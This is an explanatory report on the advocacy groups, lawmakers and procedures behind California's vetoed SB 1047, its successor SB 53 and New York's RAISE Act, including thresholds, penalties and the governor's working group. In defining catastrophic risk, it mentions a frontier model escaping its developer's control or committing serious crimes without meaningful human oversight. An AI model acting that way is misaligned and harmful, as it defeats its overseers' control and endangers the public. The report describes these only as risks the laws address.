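# Safety advocates' role in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

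## The groups, the lawmaking procedures and the basic terms

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first two American state laws on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful AI models. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) on 29 September 2025. Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December. Both laws mainly require developers to publish how they handle those risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of all three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

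In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In a joint press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three groups called it a setback and promised to keep working on legislation. The two laws that advocates later won are built on disclosure instead.

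### The advocacy groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than a charity. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists two employees and $718,870 in revenue for 2023. According to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, spoke in favor of SB 1047 in 2024. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, and it now lists national security priorities, such as chip manufacturing and malicious use.

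Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in July 2020 while she was in high school. She and Calvin, who came to Encode from the Action Fund and became its general counsel, were the group's main voices on SB 53. According to Encode's *Donate* page, the group refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those AI companies' ordinary employees. Its named funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

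Economic Security California Action is an economic policy group, not an AI group. It works on guaranteed income, tax credits and antimonopoly policy, according to its *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*. It got involved in the AI bills partly because of CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and its director, Teri Olle, spoke for it on SB 53. Its donors are hard to trace. Economic Security Project's *Our Supporters* lists the Ballmer Group, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the couple Chris Hughes and Sean Eldridge as the largest donors of 2024, but those gifts went to an affiliated charity, not to the California campaign arm.

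The Secure AI Project was the third sponsor of SB 53, a role the Action Fund had held on SB 1047. Thomas Woodside, its co-founder and senior policy advisor, spoke for the group when the sponsors presented the expanded bill in July 2025.

Three of these four groups share a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant-making for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors, recommended $1,621,000 of Tallinn's money for the Action Fund and $50,000 for Encode in its 2024 round. In the 2025 round it recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. A critic could fairly call the AI safety side of the coalition narrowly funded, but the grants were for general support, so they don't measure what anyone spent on either bill.

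### The legislators

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which backed SB 1047, traces his interest to salons in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. Its post *SB 1047 our side of the story* also credits the three sponsoring groups with much of that bill's detail. Seve Christian, Wiener's lead legislative staffer for SB 53, now directs California policy at Encode.

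Alex Bores, a Democrat, introduced the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, sponsored it in the State Senate. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Bores warned that the time for making policy was quickly running out and urged them to contact their own state legislators.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

In both laws, a frontier model is a broadly capable AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second, roughly the pace of a modern AI processor, would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, and 10,000 of these chips running nonstop would need about four months.

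"Broadly capable" also has a legal meaning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists the tests: a broad training data set, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. A large model that could only forecast the weather would not qualify.

The threshold measures how much computing is used to train a model, rather than how dangerous the model is. This makes it easy to apply, since a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But the threshold can become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. SB 53 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring California's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year from 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions.

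The second threshold is revenue. A large frontier developer is one whose annual gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, and it carries most of the obligations. Those obligations concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

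### Four regulatory tools

A disclosure rule requires a company to tell the public or the state what it does but lets the company decide what to do. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and handles catastrophic risk. The developer must also follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about it. But the law sets no standard for how strict the framework has to be, so a developer with a weak one can comply in full.

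A duty of care holds developers to a standard they don't set themselves. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. This duty comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person would have done in the same position. Publishing a plan does not satisfy the duty if the plan was careless. The standard is also uncertain, because a developer may not learn what "reasonable" meant until a judge rules on it.

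A ban on unsafe release applies earlier, when a company decides whether to release a model. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 included such a ban. According to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the text barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

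Outside audits combine readily with disclosure. The company publishes its rules, and someone it does not employ checks whether it follows them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed the requirement before the final votes. Without an audit, the state has to rely on what companies report and what their employees are willing to reveal.

### How a California bill becomes law

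Only a legislator can introduce a California bill, and that legislator is called its author. Micheli (2019) explained that a California bill's sponsor is the individual or group that brought it to the legislator, whereas in Congress the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. New York follows the congressional usage, so Bores was the RAISE Act's sponsor, while Wiener was SB 53's author.

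*A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*, from the California Legislative Counsel, lays out the steps. State lawyers draft the text, the author introduces it, and a rules committee sends it to the policy committee for its subject. Before each hearing, staff write an analysis that typically lists the organisations for and against. Committees and the author can amend the bill, often several times. An ordinary bill then needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The first house must agree to any changes the second makes.

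The California Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 on 28 May 2025, according to the Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), but the bill was then smaller and did not include the transparency requirements for large developers. The vote therefore does not show unanimous support for regulating frontier AI. Wiener announced the requirements on 9 July (Encode, 2025). He drew them from the work of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto and that reported on 17 June, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Wiener's office.

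The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 11 September with its final amendments, dated 5 September. Committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to 7.

A bill that clears both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto. The governor can cut items of spending but cannot otherwise edit the text, so anyone who wants changes, including the governor's staff, has to get them in before the final vote.

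### How a New York governor rewrites a bill

In New York, bargaining can continue after the legislature votes. Most bills pass in a rush in June, but by long custom the legislature holds each one until the governor's office asks for it. The governor has until the end of the year to act on them all, and controversial bills tend to wait longest. In 2025 there were more than 850 bills, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025).

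A governor who dislikes part of a bill can offer to sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from the government reform group Reinvent Albany, describes the procedure. The governor, the leaders of both houses and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private. The governor then signs the original bill, usually with a memo on the agreed changes, and the legislature passes the amending bill in the next session, mostly between January and March. The original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill. The agreement is informal, though Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which a chapter amendment had failed.

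The threat of a veto gives New York's governor most of the leverage. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, and had vetoed about one in eight. Democrats held enough seats to override her vetoes but had never done so.

People in Albany have long argued over whether advocates should accept such a bargain. In 2023 Hochul agreed to sign a bill to disclose the owners of limited liability companies once its central feature, a public database, was removed. Reinvent Albany, which had campaigned for the bill, said that she had removed its heart and that an open veto would have been better. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's Senate sponsor, preferred the amendment because it advanced the issue and legislators could return for the rest later. Bragg and Mellins,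 however, observed that once part of a bill becomes law, it is hard to build enthusiasm for the part that was dropped.

The RAISE Act went through the same process. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025) reported that Hochul signed it in a year-end batch of more than 100 bills, after weeks of talks on amendments.

### Timeline

The two bills were pending at the same time for most of 2025, but California enacted SB 53 first. By the time Hochul settled the terms of the RAISE Act, she could point to a signed law from another large state as the alternative.

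| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047; he convenes an expert working group the same month | Senator Wiener's office |
| 28 May 2025 | California Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37 to 0 | California Legislature |
| June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act | MultiState |
| 17 June 2025 | California working group publishes its final report | Senator Wiener's office |
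| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces transparency requirements for SB 53 | Encode |
| 12 September 2025 | California Assembly passes SB 53, 45 to 7 | California Legislature |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Economic Security California Action |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition of changes | MultiState |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | MultiState |
| January 2026 | New York legislators introduce the bill that amends the RAISE Act | MultiState |
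| By October 2026 | Illinois enacts its own frontier AI law | AEI |
| 1 January 2027 | California agencies begin annual reports on incidents, whistleblower reports and the law's definitions | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | MultiState |

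## SB 1047 and the September 2024 veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it a month later. An override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* described an override as possible but unusual.

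SB 1047 went much further than the disclosure laws that followed. It would have imposed requirements on developers before they trained a very expensive model and again before they released it, with penalties for causing harm that rose with the cost of the model.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

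The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

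Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown requirement would have covered the training run and copies the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one.

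SB 53's frontier AI framework descends from this protocol. An important difference is that SB 1047 required the protocol to contain measures that, if carried out, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care.

Before a model's release, the bill required its developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it itself for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. An earlier draft had only told developers to "refrain" from such a release. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer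 Protection, pointed out that this arguably required developers only to try. The committee replaced it with a flat prohibition.

After releasing a model, developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance, which included an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol was inadequate.

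The final bill would have required every developer of a covered model, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor each year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the report. Developers would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The June draft would have started audits in 2028 but barred developers from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate, a requirement dropped from the final bill.

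SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members with the Senate's consent, including experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and one member each from industry and the open-source community, whose developers share models for others to download and modify. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for auditors, safety guidance for developers and updates to the computing threshold, all subject to the board's approval.

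The bill would also have regulated companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days at full speed. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to cut off the customer's access.

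The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

### The penalties and when they applied

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalties would have been at most $10 million and $30 million.

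But these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company would not have faced them just for failing to publish its protocol. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance before any harm occurred, and the bill's provisions on damages might have helped people who were harmed. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced separate penalties, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

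The strongest enforcement therefore came after something had gone wrong. The bill's supporters expected the prospect of it to change what companies did beforehand.

### Supporters and opponents

The three sponsors' joint press release on the veto listed more than 70 academic researchers among the bill's supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. It also listed more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the service workers' union SEIU. Over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, though he called it a "tough call".

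Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature. A joint letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024) acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

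Open-source developers worried about being liable for other people's changes to their models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. The bill's final text partly addressed this concern by excluding harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled, and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning responsible as a developer. Companies that released powerful models for free download still carried some risk for what others did with them.

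Some attacks on the bill were inaccurate. The startup incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out that perjury, the offence in question, requires knowingly making a false statement. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway.

The most damaging opposition may have come from Newsom's own party. On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill if it passed. Zoe Lofgren led the group, according to Roll Call, and the other signers were Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Lou Correa, Nanette Barragán, Scott Peters, Ami Bera and Tony Cárdenas. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were still at an early stage and that the bill prioritized hypothetical dangers over demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. They also feared it would harm open-source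 software and California's economy. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, separately opposed the bill.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered them in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do much of what the bill required, and that they could not escape it by moving their headquarters, since it applied to anyone doing business in California. He also cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill, though polls on a bill this technical depend heavily on how the question describes it.

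The eight members had written on the day an Assembly committee amended the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later, to the Speaker of the Assembly, taking the amendments into account. They still opposed the bill, which they said lacked an "evidentiary basis". But they said they would support its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and they welcomed the new public reporting requirements. SB 53 later included all three.

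### What Anthropic obtained

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a position between the bill's supporters and opponents. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state penalties for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that the field was so new that the state could easily be wrong about which precautions worked. It wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and to be liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The state would enforce honesty about the protocols.

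Wiener accepted many of the requests on 15 August. Calvin set out the changes for the Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. One changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care".

| Anthropic's request | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Restrict enforcement before harm occurs | Largely: penalties needed harm or imminent risk, but court orders did not |
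| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, though some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for AI models and computing | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | No |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | No |
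| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

The amended bill's provisions on fines were in one respect weaker than Anthropic's proposal, which would have let the state act against a developer that failed to publish a protocol or lied about it, even if no one was harmed.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and what Anthropic had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The sponsors later told the press that Anthropic believed the bill was good on balance, which is accurate but leaves out the doubt. Brice described the company as declining to support or oppose the bill outright. Anthropic, a leading developer which the bill would have regulated, also told Newsom in the letter that the burden of compliance was feasible.

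### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave three main objections in his message to the Senate.

Newsom first objected that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". His concern about coverage had merit because the $100 million threshold was fixed, and committee staff had noted in June that the Legislature might need to revisit it if training became cheaper. But the natural remedy for that problem is a law that covers more models.

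His next objection, by contrast, was that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is a sensible complaint about harms that depend on where a system is used, such as bias in a hiring tool, but it is much less persuasive for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, so the danger depends on what the model can do for anyone with access to it.

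Finally, Newsom wrote that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he evidently wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing. Lofgren had made a similar argument all summer. In an August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones, and Newsom also wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks".

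Newsom's concessions were just as important for what came next. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also rejected the claim that AI was purely a federal matter, saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He disagreed on this with OpenAI and with Lofgren, who repeated after the veto that the issue belonged at the federal level.

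He did not criticize the audits, the shutdown capability, the customer checks or the size of the penalties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to describe it.

### How the sponsors read it

Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped craft it. But he welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role, and said he looked forward to engaging with the expert working group Newsom was convening.

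The three sponsors stressed different things. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" and its wish to keep regulation light. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Gandhi said young people would suffer from the lack of safeguards. Neither accused Newsom of giving in to anyone, which was probably prudent, since they would need his signature on the next bill.

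Wiener also complained about the process in an interview with KQED's *California Blinks*. He said he had met with the bill's fiercest opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism, but that the governor's office had never engaged with his while the bill was moving through the Legislature. Newsom generally does not comment on pending bills, as GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* noted, so his public silence proves little. But that practice does not prevent a governor's staff from talking privately with a bill's author, and if Wiener is right, he had no chance to fix the problems that Newsom later named.

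### Did Newsom object to the design, or yield to pressure?

There is evidence that Newsom objected to SB 1047's design rather than to AI regulation in general. He signed 17 AI bills that session, on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency. Most of them dealt with specific, visible harms, which fits the reasoning in his veto message. He also committed in writing to further legislation, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to please the industry.

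Newsom's first two objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which is another measure of size. It has no test for high-risk settings or sensitive data. If those two objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He may have changed his mind, and the working group gave him a better answer to the third objection. But the clearest difference between the bills is how much they demanded of companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a very light-touch approach.

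Some evidence supports the view that industry pressure influenced Newsom's veto. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. Earlier in September, Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. After the veto, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, publicly thanked Newsom. Newsom also chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and startup founder who had campaigned against SB 1047, to help lead the work on its replacement.

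None of this shows that Newsom gave in. Both sides lobbied heavily, and the bill's supporters had unions, film stars and favorable polls. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, listed the veto among its major policy wins of the year, but by its count Newsom signed 30 of the bills it opposed and vetoed 21. Business opposition alone therefore does not explain the veto. The remark about the last caller could equally describe a governor who was undecided.

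Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could judge what the bill would do to the AI industry, and that with so many industry voices calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked like the safer step. This account seems the most plausible, and it doesn't require Newsom to have acted out of strong conviction or given in to pressure. It explains why he borrowed his opponents' arguments without accepting their conclusion that California should stay out, and why his stated reasons do not fit together well. It also means that conviction and pressure are hard to separate, because much of what Newsom heard about the bill's design came from people lobbying against it.

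### What each reading implied for the next bill

Read literally, the veto message called for a very different law. Brice reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings, where it makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Such a bill would regulate banks, hospitals and employers as well as AI developers, and would largely miss the catastrophic risks that the sponsors cared about. Wiener could more easily meet the demand for evidence by waiting for the working group's report and building a bill on its findings, which would make it awkward for Newsom to call the result unscientific.

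If pressure was the real obstacle, the sponsors had to reduce the number of powerful people who wanted a veto. This meant removing the provisions companies fought hardest, winning open support from at least one large developer, and involving the governor's office before the final vote. It also made sense to start from the parts of SB 1047 that its critics had already accepted.

Both approaches led towards transparency, and much of the outline was already in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans whose contents they choose, punishes false statements about those plans and creates no new regulator. It allows 15 days to report most incidents, a deadline Anthropic had requested and Wiener had refused the year before. The overlap does not prove that he worked from the letter. SB 53 also left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had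 paired with transparency. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

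## From the veto to a transparency bill, October 2024 to July 2025

Wiener rebuilt his bill in two steps. In late February 2025 he proposed a version of SB 53 that contained only whistleblower protection for employees of AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after Newsom's working group published its final report, he added requirements for published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting.

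### The February bill and CalCompute

Wiener took both parts of the February bill from SB 1047, where even opponents such as Lofgren and Eshoo had accepted them.

Some safety advocates were disappointed that the new bill had none of SB 1047's reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). But Wiener had not given up on those requirements. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported in late March that he wanted to use the working group's findings to shape SB 53. The small bill passed the Senate in May without a vote against, and he could still expand it in the Assembly.

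CalCompute is meant to be a computing cluster that university researchers and startups can use to study and build large AI systems. SB 53 would only have created a consortium to design it, with 14 unpaid members, within the Government Operations Agency. The consortium would have reported to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolved. Universities and national laboratories would have had four seats, labour organisations three, ethicists and public interest groups three, and technical experts four. The report would have had to estimate the cost of building and running the cluster, suggest sources of funding and propose rules for who could use it.

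The consortium would have tried to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then have accepted private donations for it. Even the planning depended on the Legislature setting money aside. The agency estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, according to *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the bill. CalCompute also gave people with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to back SB 53, which probably helps explain why the University of California was among its supporters in July.

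### The working group and its method

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to lead the working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's computing college, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a press release, the Governor of California (2025) described their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", close to the wording of his veto message. Li had campaigned against SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss her group's findings as the work of safety advocates.

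The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It combined technical research with historical case studies, and relied on the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, for the state of the science. The report argued that evidence includes sound predictions as well as harms that have already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

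This argument helped the sponsors a great deal. Lofgren and Newsom had both contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones, but Bommasani and colleagues did not accept that a harm must occur before a state may act. They also cited companies' disclosures since the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

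They described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing, and noted that some experts expected society-wide harm within months while others thought it decades away. They therefore recommended policies that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. A legislator could support such policies without first deciding which experts were right.

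### The tobacco comparison and "trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues drew much of their case for disclosure from the history of the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The companies had lobbied for the single line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' evidence public. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

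The group concluded that AI companies, like tobacco companies, know more about their products' risks than anyone else does, and that the law should make them share what they know. It also concluded that disclosure is not enough, because a company can still distort the evidence. Under its slogan, "trust but verify," developers describe their own technology and outsiders check what they say.

The writers used the oil industry to support the second half of the slogan. ExxonMobil's researchers had forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The writers argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence much earlier.

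Commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, which tobacco companies never did. The paper cautioned that it was not attributing tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. Another weakness of the comparison is that AI companies have less settled knowledge to hide, because the harm from smoking was measurable by the mid-1950s, whereas the catastrophic risks of AI are still largely forecasts. The comparison works better as an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, which a company can stop when the findings become inconvenient.

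### What the group recommended

The group named five areas where companies disclosed too little: how they obtain training data, reduce risks, protect their models from theft, and test them before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers. The developers averaged 31% for disclosure about reducing risks and 15% for disclosure about their models' effects on the world. The group preferred publication to confidential filing with a state agency, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. SB 53 covered risk reduction, security and testing, but not training data or later use.

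The group wanted people with no commercial ties to a developer to test its models. Such testers are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they have less reason to please it. But many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so the group favored a "safe harbor", or legal protection for outside researchers who test models in the public interest. The July bill had no safe harbor. The audits added to it later that month would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol, a narrower task than testing how dangerous its models were.

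The group looked to incident-reporting systems for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said the list of reportable events should be short at first, so that serious reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and that the state should revise the list as it learns. The group warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it.

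The group's advice on scope was the most awkward for Wiener. It compared four ways of deciding whom a law covers, based on the size of the developer, the cost of the model, the model's measured capabilities, or its effect on society. The group found tests of company size "generally undesirable", since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. It advised against using training compute alone, because compute thresholds quickly become outdated and give little information about how people will use a model. It said compute could serve as a first filter to pick out developers for closer examination. The group considered tests of capability and effect more promising but not yet practical.

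The group also recommended whistleblower protection that reaches beyond violations of existing law.

### How advocates responded to the draft

The working group received more than 60 comments on its March draft, and academics, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. It summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so it is hard to connect any change in the final version to a particular advocate.

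Encode (2025), already a sponsor of SB 53, welcomed the draft on the day it appeared and emphasised that the draft's advice on audits and whistleblowers included key provisions of SB 1047. Koji Flynn-Do, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told CalMatters (2025) that there was "something for people on both sides". His group had started three months earlier, in December 2024. Bloomberg Law reported that other critics of the industry wanted tougher compliance rules.

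The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also filed comments, commending the working group's exploration of the issues (CDT 2025). In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wrote as individual staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Part of their submission covered liability and insurance, which SB 53 would not address. In a separate comment, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the draft for recognising that different AI policies should cover different sets of models. Anthropic supported light-touch rules on publishing safety and security protocols in its response, much as it had the year before.

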